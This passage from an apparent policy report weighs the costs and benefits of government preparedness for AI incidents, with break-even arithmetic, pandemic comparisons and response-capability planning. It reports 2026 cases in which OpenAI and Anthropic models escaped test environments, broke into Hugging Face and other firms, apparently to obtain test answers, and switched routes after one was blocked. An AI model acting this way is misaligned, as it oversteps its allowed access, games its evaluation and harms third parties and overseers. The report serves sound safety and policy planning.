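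For an avoided-loss model, the worst gap in the data is the financial cost of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had told their investors. When a company had disclosed nothing relevant, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had withheld the cost. Mandatory reports may eventually be more complete, but the California and New York laws do not require anyone to publish them.

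### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These are probably the best-documented cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control, but even they provide little information about losses.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives the dates:

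| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Models begin to reach the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
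| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI informs the public |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice. Hugging Face was faster and had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The models had run code in 41 places on Hugging Face's live servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They had also entered four accounts on other services. OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it was notifying the owners of those services, had brought in outside reviewers, and had found no effect on its own customers' data.

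Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A vendor had given the models internet access by mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported the disclosure on 31 July, so the earliest breach may have gone unnoticed for about three months, and until the review Anthropic seemed to have had no such incidents.

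There seems to be no public figure for the cost of any of these breaches. OpenAI acknowledged that tighter controls were slowing its research but did not estimate the monetary value of the delay. Other losses would include the time Hugging Face's staff spent on containment and repairs. A lawsuit might eventually produce a figure, although a legal penalty is a poor measure of damage. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its models.

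The number of incidents is just as unclear. The July disclosures described four main cases, and California's lawsuit covers 80. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These are counts of different things, so anyone estimating a yearly probability first has to decide how serious an event must be to count.

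### What comparable failures cost

Software failures provide better cost figures. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars in American losses. The £50 billion AI incident in this report's opening example is therefore not far beyond the estimated losses from one faulty software update.

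These cases are a reasonable guide to what would happen if a widely used AI model suddenly failed or a criminal used one to spread malicious software, but a poor guide to an attack that adapts as defenders respond, or to a biological weapon made with AI's help. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if insurers then withdrew cover and businesses stopped investing. They reason from what happened to terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many of the contributors work in insurance. Their example still shows that the estimated loss can change more than tenfold depending on which indirect effects are counted.

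Cyber insurers also have few disasters to learn from, so they build catastrophe models from scenarios. A modeller defines an event, such as a three-day failure at a large cloud company, and works out which policyholders depend on that company. The modeller then estimates what each would lose and adds up the claims. Finally, the modeller attaches a probability, often by estimating the loss that an insurer would exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. Evidence can support most of these steps, but the probability of an event that has never happened is still largely a judgement.

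AI insurers do not yet have such models. Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same few suppliers, which a modeller would need to know. For now, insurers limit their own exposure by refusing to cover failures at the main AI companies and by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars. A government cannot do the same, because it has to deal with whatever damage private insurance leaves out.

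Forecasters have tried to estimate the missing probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists gave a median estimate of 12% for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median among forecasters with strong track records was about 2%. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates imply about 0.16% and 0.03% a year. The two medians differ sixfold, predate ChatGPT, and concern a catastrophe far larger than a £50 billion incident. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that it was too early to speculate about the frequency or severity of failures that arise when many AI agents interact.

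### What four quiet years prove

No AI incident is known to have caused a loss of £50 billion. To see how much comfort to take from that, suppose that the yearly probability p is constant and that one year's luck does not affect the next. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so long a quiet spell would have only a 5% chance of happening:

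(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so n is about 4.

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The 53% figure is an upper bound, not a forecast, and few people would put the true probability near it. But the quiet record alone is not enough to reject 20% or 30%. It would take 149 quiet years to bring the upper bound below 2%, the probability at which the programme in the opening example broke even.

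Even 53% is too low if the danger is growing. If the probability doubled each year, four quiet years would be compatible with a probability as high as 87% in the fourth year, because the first three years, when the danger was lower, provide little evidence about the fourth.

People have had billions of conversations with AI models without a disaster. Counting these uses instead of years gives good evidence about failures that happen in one conversation at a time. The evidence is weak when a defect would affect every user of a model at once, because all those conversations amount to only a few trials of that kind of failure.

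### How AI incidents differ from pandemics

| | Pandemics | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 476 recorded epidemics since 1600, four influenza pandemics since 1918 | About four years of wide use |
| Stability of the hazard | Changes over decades | Changes within months |
| Adaptive adversaries | Viruses evolve but do not plan | Criminals plan around defences, and models can find ways around controls |
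| Shared points of failure | Few, because infection spreads from person to person | Three companies supply more than 80% of deployments |
| Effect of preparation on behaviour | Little effect on whether a new virus appears | May lead companies to release or adopt AI sooner |

The short record is a bigger problem because the hazard is changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Some of that growth must come from closer attention rather than more attacks, but either would make the 2024 figure a bad basis for a forecast.

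Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers were rating the risk of accidents accurately by the 1970s, when the industry had hardly any accidents to study, and give much of the credit to inspections by the insurers' own engineers. Tests of AI models could help insurers estimate risk in a similar way. But these tests may be out of date when the next model arrives, whereas a nuclear plant stays much the same for years after an inspection.

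Safeguards against AI incidents can lose their value within days. OpenAI's staff had blocked the models' first route by 6 July, and two days later the models began using another. An analyst who had measured how well the first fix worked would have learned little about the following week. Viruses can also evolve to escape vaccines, but this usually takes months.

Shared suppliers make losses larger and harder to spread. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three competing AI companies involved one outside firm. But a shared supplier that finds a fault can also correct it for every customer at once, an advantage that pandemics lack. Trout and colleagues add that most companies building AI applications keep a second supplier ready. Whether concentration raises or lowers the expected loss therefore depends on how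 fast the supplier notices a fault. OpenAI took 11 days to notice one.

The effect on behaviour could undo a programme's benefits. In the opening example, a response team cuts the loss from a £50 billion incident by 10%. If the yearly probability is 4%, the expected loss falls from £2 billion to £1.8 billion. But if companies take more risks because they know the team exists, and the probability rises to 4.44%, the expected loss returns to £2 billion. Nobody could detect such a small rise. The risk is plausible, since Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and reassurance might speed them up. A fair account would also have to include the benefits of faster adoption.

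### Which steps of the avoided-loss model survive

The yearly probability of a crisis is the part of Glennerster and colleagues' avoided-loss model that cannot be estimated for AI. They drew on centuries of epidemics, but AI has no comparable record, so an analyst cannot add up the expected loss over all sizes of incident. It is more honest to leave the probability unspecified and calculate how high it would have to be for the programme's expected benefits to cover its cost.

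Analysts can still estimate the cost of a crisis for some scenarios. They can estimate the damage from a three-day failure of a major AI service to within perhaps a factor of three or four, using the CrowdStrike outage and businesses' records of lost sales. For a model that spreads across computers in several countries, the estimate might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Averaging the two estimates would hide this difference in uncertainty.

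The share of the loss that a programme removes is easier to estimate when the harm builds up over time:

avoided loss per incident = loss per day × days saved compared with the baseline

Suppose a faulty update to a popular model costs businesses £2 billion a day and its developer, working alone, would need five days to fix it. A government team that shortened this to four days would avoid £2 billion, or 20% of the loss. Officials could use exercises to test how many days a fix would take, but not how likely such an incident is in a given year.

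The baseline matters as much for AI as it did for vaccines. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. A government team arriving on 16 July would have prevented little further damage there, though it might have traced the source sooner and warned the other services. Crediting such a team with preventing the whole cost of the breach would greatly exaggerate its benefit.

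Discounting can also be used for AI incidents, but the period should be much shorter. The $712 billion estimate for pandemics is based on losses that continue and grow forever. For AI, an analyst could reasonably count only about five years of losses and redo the calculation every year, since few of the inputs would still be right by the end of that period.

### If AI accidents are frequent

Most arguments about preparedness assume that crises are rare. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that damaging AI accidents may become a normal part of life. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct errors. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems. Each accident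 might cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe, but together they could offset much of what AI adds to the economy.

Jackson describes four futures, in which the costs of accidents and other disruption are much lower, slightly lower, slightly higher or much higher than AI's benefits. In the two where costs and benefits are close, a country that manages accidents well can overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits worth 100 a year and accidents cost it 95, leaving 5. A rival with the same benefits and 5% lower accident costs keeps 9.75. If the rival starts five years late, its total net benefits catch up a little over five years after it starts.

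The argument depends on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If accidents cost 10 instead of 95, the leader keeps 90 a year and the rival 90.5, and the rival needs 900 years to catch up. Jackson does not estimate which future is most likely, and describes the costs so far as relatively modest. When RAND published the paper on 6 July 2026, those costs had also fallen mostly on the people and organisations that caused them. Two days later, OpenAI's models began the activity that led to the breach of Hugging Face, which had done nothing to cause it.

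Preparedness would be much easier to value if accidents were frequent. With 20 a year costing £500 million each, the annual loss would be £10 billion, and a £100 million programme would need to prevent only 1% of it to cover its cost. Four years of records would contain about 80 accidents, enough to put the true rate between roughly 16 and 25 a year if it had stayed constant. Officials would also have records of how quickly a response team worked. They could compare the accidents it attended with the others, although they would have to allow for the team being sent to the worst ones.

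Those records would still not show how likely a much larger disaster is, so a government would need to value its preparations for moderate and severe incidents separately. The same team might handle both, as long as routine accidents did not keep it too busy to respond to a severe one.

Frequent accidents would also raise the question of who should pay to prepare for them. A company that bears the cost of its own accidents already has a reason to prepare, so public money may only replace what the company would have spent anyway. The case for public spending is stronger when the damage falls on others, as it did at Hugging Face.

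## How likely must a disaster be for preparation to pay?

A programme that costs £100 million a year and removes 10% of the loss from an AI incident breaks even if a £50 billion incident has a 2% chance of happening each year, or a £500 billion incident a 0.2% chance. Officials who cannot agree on how likely a disaster is may still agree on whether the chance is above this break-even probability. But they still have to estimate what share of the loss the programme would remove. The much larger budgets that some economists have proposed for AI depend on guesses about effectiveness too.

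### Working out the threshold

A programme breaks even when the expected loss it avoids each year (the probability p, times the share removed s, times the loss L) equals its yearly cost, C:

p × s × L = C

break-even probability = C ÷ (s × L)

For the programme in the opening example:

£100 million ÷ (10% × £50 billion) = 2%

£100 million ÷ (10% × £500 billion) = 0.2%

If the programme removes only 1% of the loss, each threshold rises tenfold. For small losses the threshold exceeds 100%, so the programme justifies its cost only if there is more than one incident a year on average.

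| Loss from one incident | Threshold if the programme removes 10% | Threshold if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 100 incidents a year | 1,000 incidents a year |
| £1 billion | 1 incident a year | 10 incidents a year |
| £50 billion | 2% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
| £500 billion | 0.2% chance a year | 2% chance a year |

Many officials would accept that a £50 billion AI incident has at least a 2% chance of happening each year. Few would accept 20%, although four years without such an incident cannot rule it out. The programme breaks even at 2% if a response team would remove 10% of the loss, but at 20% if the team would remove only 1%. An official who does not know which reduction to expect therefore cannot tell whether the programme is worth its cost, even with a fairly firm view of the danger.

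The thresholds in the table are too high for a programme that helps with several kinds of incident. If the same team also removed 10% of the loss from a £1 billion incident every two years, it would save £50 million a year, half the programme's cost, and the threshold for the £50 billion incident would fall from 2% to 1%. False alarms raise the threshold, because their expected cost belongs in C. If the team caused one needless £500 million shutdown every ten years, the programme's annual cost would rise from £100 million to £150 million, and the threshold from 2% to 3%.

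Break-even analysis can also weaken the case for spending. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it to American counter-terrorism in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They calculated that, to justify its cost, the increase in spending since 2001 would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, or more than four a day. Even without a precise estimate of the terrorist threat, there is reason to doubt that it stops so many.

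The benefits of a programme that only just passes the test merely equal its costs. The best budget is usually well below the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on information security, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to the control of AI agents. If a £50 billion incident has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £1 billion a year and the limit is about £370 million. The £100 million programme is far below that limit but has no net benefit, so a budget that is small relative to the expected loss can still be badly spent.

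### Small accidents and a national research programme

RAND researchers have applied this reasoning to AI at least twice. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), Jackson and Frelinger consider what would have to be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. They built scenarios by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later used these scenarios to argue that accidents costing millions to billions of dollars may become common. For losses of that size, the case for preparedness depends on how often incidents happen, which a few years of incident reports could show.

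Reasoning by analogy gives the loss figures some basis in evidence, but it may miss kinds of AI incident that have no precedent. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how insurers in the American government's terrorism insurance programme estimate each year what hypothetical attacks would cost them. The scenarios include a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms at once. A treasury could commission similar estimates for unprecedented AI incidents. These would improve the estimate of L, but not of p.

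A RAND study from March 2026 used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Such research is mostly meant to prevent incidents, but the same arithmetic applies to preparing for them. Suppose a government spends $10 billion and the benefits last ten years. Ignoring discounting, the research must save $1 billion a year to break even. If it removes 10% of expected losses from AI, those losses must be at least $10 billion a year. If it removes 1%, they must be at least $100 billion a year, or about 0.3% of American GDP.

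Including AI's benefits can change the answer. If more trustworthy systems led businesses to adopt AI sooner, and this raised American output by only 0.01%, the gain would be about $3 billion a year. The programme would repay its cost in under four years without preventing a single disaster. That might be a good reason to fund research, but it would not be evidence about preparedness, so a business case should report the gains from earlier adoption separately from those of preventing disasters.

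### Spending to avoid extinction

The largest proposed budgets come from economists who consider the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

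Jones then asks what share of GDP a country should spend each year until the danger has passed. The model counts only people alive today and uses these inputs:

| Input | Main case | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
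| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

In the main case, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Across them, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, zero in 33%, and between zero and 1% in only about 2%.

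The value of life explains why most cases support so much spending, and assumed effectiveness explains most of the exceptions. In the model, the right budget is zero if:

effectiveness × years of spending × value of the removable risk < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, the value of the removable risk is 0.6 years of GDP. With 50% of the risk removable and an effectiveness of 10, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were five times less effective, or could remove only 10% of the risk, the left side would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing.

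Jones chose wide ranges for both effectiveness inputs because there was little evidence to narrow them. A simulation that gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 99% does not show that high values are plausible. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts on which measures might work, and describe the effectiveness of existing options as uncertain. Money may also do little to change AI companies' incentives. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones called their race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not stop the others.

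The large budgets also seem to depend on an error in the model. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk of extinction by 0.33 percentage points. After discounting, Jones values the rest of an average person's life at about 120 years of consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP:

benefit = 0.33% × 120 = 0.4 years of GDP

The recommended programme would therefore cost about four times what it saves. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the full cost is included, the "years of spending" cancel out of the condition above, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the main case is zero. A rough recalculation suggests that some spending would be justified in only about 15% of the simulations.

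Jones also gives a simpler estimate, which assumes that spending 1% more would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying this ratio (0.01) by a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption gives 1.8% of GDP. If that is the total for ten years, it comes to 0.18% of GDP a year, which is still more than $50 billion for the United States. The argument for spending therefore still holds after the error is corrected, but it depends even more on how effective the spending is, because the 0.01 is also a guess.

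Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure with a different method. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, one of the least worried AI experts. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely. A government can only fund programmes that might reduce the risk, so a programme's value depends on how much of the risk it removes.

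### Leaving out future generations

Some philosophers argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involves, because it would also prevent all future lives. Jones's main results do not depend on this argument. Shulman and Thornley do not rely on it either, and argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending than governments now provide. Many voters do not accept that failing to create future people is a great loss, and governments that did accept it could impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk. Cost-benefit analysis avoids both problems, and governments already use it.

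Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take estimates for the next 100 years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade

At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

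At $10 million per statistical life, a programme that removed only one-hundredth of this risk would be worth $1,000 to each American, or about $34 billion a year for the whole country. Shulman and Thornley discuss measures such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and methods for detecting engineered viruses. Some of these would also help in ordinary epidemics.

Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimate the most speculative of the three, and it accounts for more than half of the total. Without it, the risk to an average American falls from about 1% to about 0.4% a decade. The case for AI programmes therefore depends on Ord's AI estimate, but the case for preventing catastrophes in general holds without it. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the risk is the same in every decade, although they acknowledge that the greatest danger from AI might come later.

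An AI incident response team could provide only a small part of these benefits. It might shorten an outage or stop a stolen model from spreading, but nobody has shown that it would save many lives in a disaster that kills 5 billion people. A programme that passes the test also may not save the most lives for the money. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that some health programmes in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. That comparison matters most for aid budgets, because governments usually prioritise risks to their own citizens.

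### When the worst cases decide the answer

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) derived a "dismal theorem" in which, under certain assumptions about a fat-tailed risk, the expected value of protection has no upper limit. Break-even analysis would then be useless, because every programme that gave some protection in the worst cases would pass.

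A pound is worth more to people who have become poorer. In a common formula, which Jones also uses, its value quadruples each time income halves. But very bad outcomes are less likely than moderately bad ones, so the result depends on whether the value of a pound rises faster than the probability falls as outcomes get worse. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Income falls to | Value of an extra £1 | Chance, thin tail | Expected value | Chance, fat tail | Expected value |
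|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A half | £4 | 1% | 4p | 1% | 4p |
| A quarter | £16 | 0.1% | 1.6p | 0.33% | 5.3p |
| An eighth | £64 | 0.01% | 0.64p | 0.11% | 7.1p |

In the thin-tailed case, each further halving is ten times less likely than the one before, so the expected values shrink and add up to less than 7p. In the fat-tailed case, each is only three times less likely, so the expected values keep growing and their sum has no limit. Weitzman showed that people can face a fat tail merely because they have too little data to know how variable the outcomes are. AI meets that condition. Weitzman also listed runaway computer systems and pandemics among the few other dangers that might be comparable with extreme climate change.

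William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to risk, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), objected to the assumption that an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as income approaches zero. If that value has any upper limit, the expected benefit is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

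The theorem is also hard to apply here because it concerns the value of a pound that is certain to reach people after a disaster. A response team that had lost its staff and computers would deliver nothing, so its benefits might be smallest in the cases that count most in the calculation.

These objections are convincing enough that no treasury should treat the value of protection as infinite. Weitzman did not want the infinity taken literally either. His more practical point was that the answer can depend heavily on where an analyst cuts off the tail. In Glennerster and colleagues' pandemic model, for example, removing the cap on severity more than doubled the expected annual loss. Anyone who values an AI programme should therefore report how much of its benefit comes from the most extreme cases, because if most of it does, the calculation depends on assumptions that nobody can test.

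### Why large programmes compete with one another

Even when two catastrophes are unrelated, a government cannot always decide separately whether to prevent each of them. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck demonstrated this in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They compared the share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avoid a catastrophe, w, with the share that avoiding it would cost, c. With the same formula for the value of a pound as before, each catastrophe has a benefit and a cost in terms of welfare:

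benefit b = w ÷ (1 − w)

cost k = c ÷ (1 − c)

The best plan is the group of projects with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (1 + k) for each project, multiplied together

Doing nothing scores 1. Suppose avoiding either of two catastrophes would be worth 20% of consumption and cost 18%. Then b is 0.25 and k is about 0.22 for each.

avoid one: 1.25 ÷ 1.22 ≈ 1.02

avoid both: 1.50 ÷ (1.22 × 1.22) ≈ 1.01

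Each project passes its own cost-benefit test, yet the government should choose only one. Paying for the first project makes people poorer, so the cost of the second is a greater burden. Avoiding the first catastrophe also makes people richer in future, so avoiding further losses is worth less to them.

Economists have separately estimated that avoiding each of several catastrophes would be worth a very large sum. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), Martin and Pindyck included deaths and found that avoiding major pandemics would be worth 10% or more of annual consumption. Growiec and Prettner's figure for AI is also at least 10%. Nuclear war and climate change would add more, and no country could pay the total. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* similarly argues that conventional analysis works best on one issue at a time and can fail for pandemics, nuclear war and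 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

This problem hardly matters for programmes of the size governments are now considering. A £100 million programme costs about 0.003% of British national income, which is far too little to change what a pound is worth to anyone. A treasury can therefore appraise it separately from a pandemic programme of similar size, unless the two overlap. For example, they might need the same scarce staff, or both appraisals might include the benefit of containing a virus designed with AI.

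### Choosing between AI and pandemics

A treasury should compare how much each programme would reduce expected losses with its next £100 million, rather than how large each danger is. Even if pandemics cause greater expected losses, the AI programme could be the better purchase if it would remove a much bigger share of the loss it addresses.

Suppose a pandemic programme and an AI programme each cost £100 million a year, and each breaks even if the crisis it prepares for has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. Estimates based on epidemic records and simulations give a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 a yearly chance of roughly 0.5% to 3%. For the AI incident, suppose advisers' estimates range from 0.1% to 10%.

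| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio, pandemic programme | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Benefit-cost ratio, AI programme | 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 |

The AI programme is clearly better on the averages, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the 10% estimate, which may have the least evidence behind it. A treasury that ranked programmes this way would tend to favour whichever danger its advisers understood least, and would encourage departments to seek out experts who give high estimates. Ignoring the 10% estimate would also be a mistake, because it might be correct. The treasury should ask what evidence supports it, such as near misses or tests showing that a model can carry out the attack, and give it less weight if there is none.

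The treasury also has to examine s, the share of the loss that each programme would remove. For a £50 billion incident with probability p, the £100 million programme breaks even when p × s is 0.2%. A 2% chance and a 10% reduction meet this condition, as do a 1% chance and a 20% reduction. Two officials who put the chance at 1% and 2% can therefore both support the programme if it would remove at least 20% of the loss. Exercises can provide some evidence about s within a year, whereas p may remain in dispute for decades.

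The evidence for pandemic programmes is stronger because governments have seen vaccines, laboratories and contact tracing work in real outbreaks, although economists disagree about how much a given budget would achieve. But hiring the first few specialists who can recognise and contain an AI incident might reduce expected losses more than adding the same money to a large health budget. The treasury could fund that first team for two or three years and require evidence from exercises before expanding it, while making longer commitments to pandemic laboratories, whose value changes more slowly. If officials cannot agree even on a range for p, they can choose capabilities that would help in many different incidents.

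## Which AI incident response capabilities should a government fund first?

A government should probably fund coordination first. That means naming a lead for each kind of AI incident, keeping officials on duty at all hours and maintaining working contacts at AI and cloud companies. These measures cost little and would help in most incidents. The ability to contain an incident should come next, because coordination achieves nothing if nobody can stop the harm. The main study behind this order is a small pilot, so the order is only a reasonable starting point.

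### What a response needs

Much of the research on AI incident response deals with loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Most of the steps described in the two papers would also apply to an AI-assisted cyberattack or the failure of a widely used model.

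A response starts when someone notices the incident and tells the government. Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on AI companies' own tests and monitoring, with few checks by outsiders. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and a model that anyone can download may have no one monitoring it. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

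Mengesha and colleagues note that California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026 and that New York's begins in January 2027. They also list an EU duty for high-risk AI systems from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 or later. In Britain, a Bill now before Parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

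A report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), similarly said that early factory laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He recalled that Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

Someone then has to decide whether the event is an emergency and who is in charge. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a firm decision during its breach, for example, OpenAI left the affected system online for eight days after the first alert.

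Next comes technical diagnosis, in which specialists find out which model is responsible, where it is running and whether it is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as a group of AI agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. These are automatic cut-offs like those that halt a stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. A hostile system might adapt to an automatic cut-off, so Gruetzemacher recommends that officials escalate in planned stages and check the effect of each. Some accidents would happen too fast to diagnose first, so engineers have to install the circuit-breakers before the incident.

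Containment stops the harm by cutting off what the AI needs to operate, such as computers, networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher describes three levels: the mildest includes isolating particular systems, the middle one includes shutting down networks, and the most extreme includes cutting power to whole regions to prevent human extinction. A new response unit should start with the mildest. Much of that work would fall to the organisations that use AI agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged these organisations to limit agents' access and keep the ability to shut the agents down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

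Containment also has to last until specialists have removed the threat. If a model has left dormant copies on other computers, ending the shutdown too soon would let them run again, and officials would have to restart containment.

During an incident, the government has to tell people which services are down, what to do instead and what it does not yet know. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (CNAS, 2025) argues that a well-rehearsed response would also prevent the kind of panic that held back nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. That is plausible, although those accidents might have damaged the industry however well officials had handled them.

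Recovery means restoring services and repairing damage, including damage from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. A hospital that can work on paper for two days makes that decision easier, and it will also cope better with an ordinary computer failure.

When harm accumulates steadily, an hour saved at any of these steps is worth the same, but some hours are much cheaper to save than others. Take the earlier example of a faulty update that costs businesses £2 billion a day. Suppose a duty roster costs £1 million a year and would save one day of confusion about who is in charge:

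break-even probability = £1 million ÷ £2 billion = 0.05% a year

Saving a day of diagnosis would probably require a team of specialists costing many times as much as the roster. But the roster cannot replace the specialists, because it saves a day only if someone can carry out the decision.

### Choosing capabilities without probabilities

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Under deep uncertainty, planners can instead ask which capabilities would help in many different futures. American defence planners and Dutch flood planners use versions of this approach, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI.

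They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI and cyberattacks involving AI. For each kind, they varied the scenarios using three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for scenarios to cover them. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would fit the combination in which nobody intended the harm, few people had access and the AI acted without human approval.

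The American government once based a national list of capabilities on 15 planning scenarios, which were chosen for variety rather than likelihood. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list favoured capabilities for dealing with terrorists.

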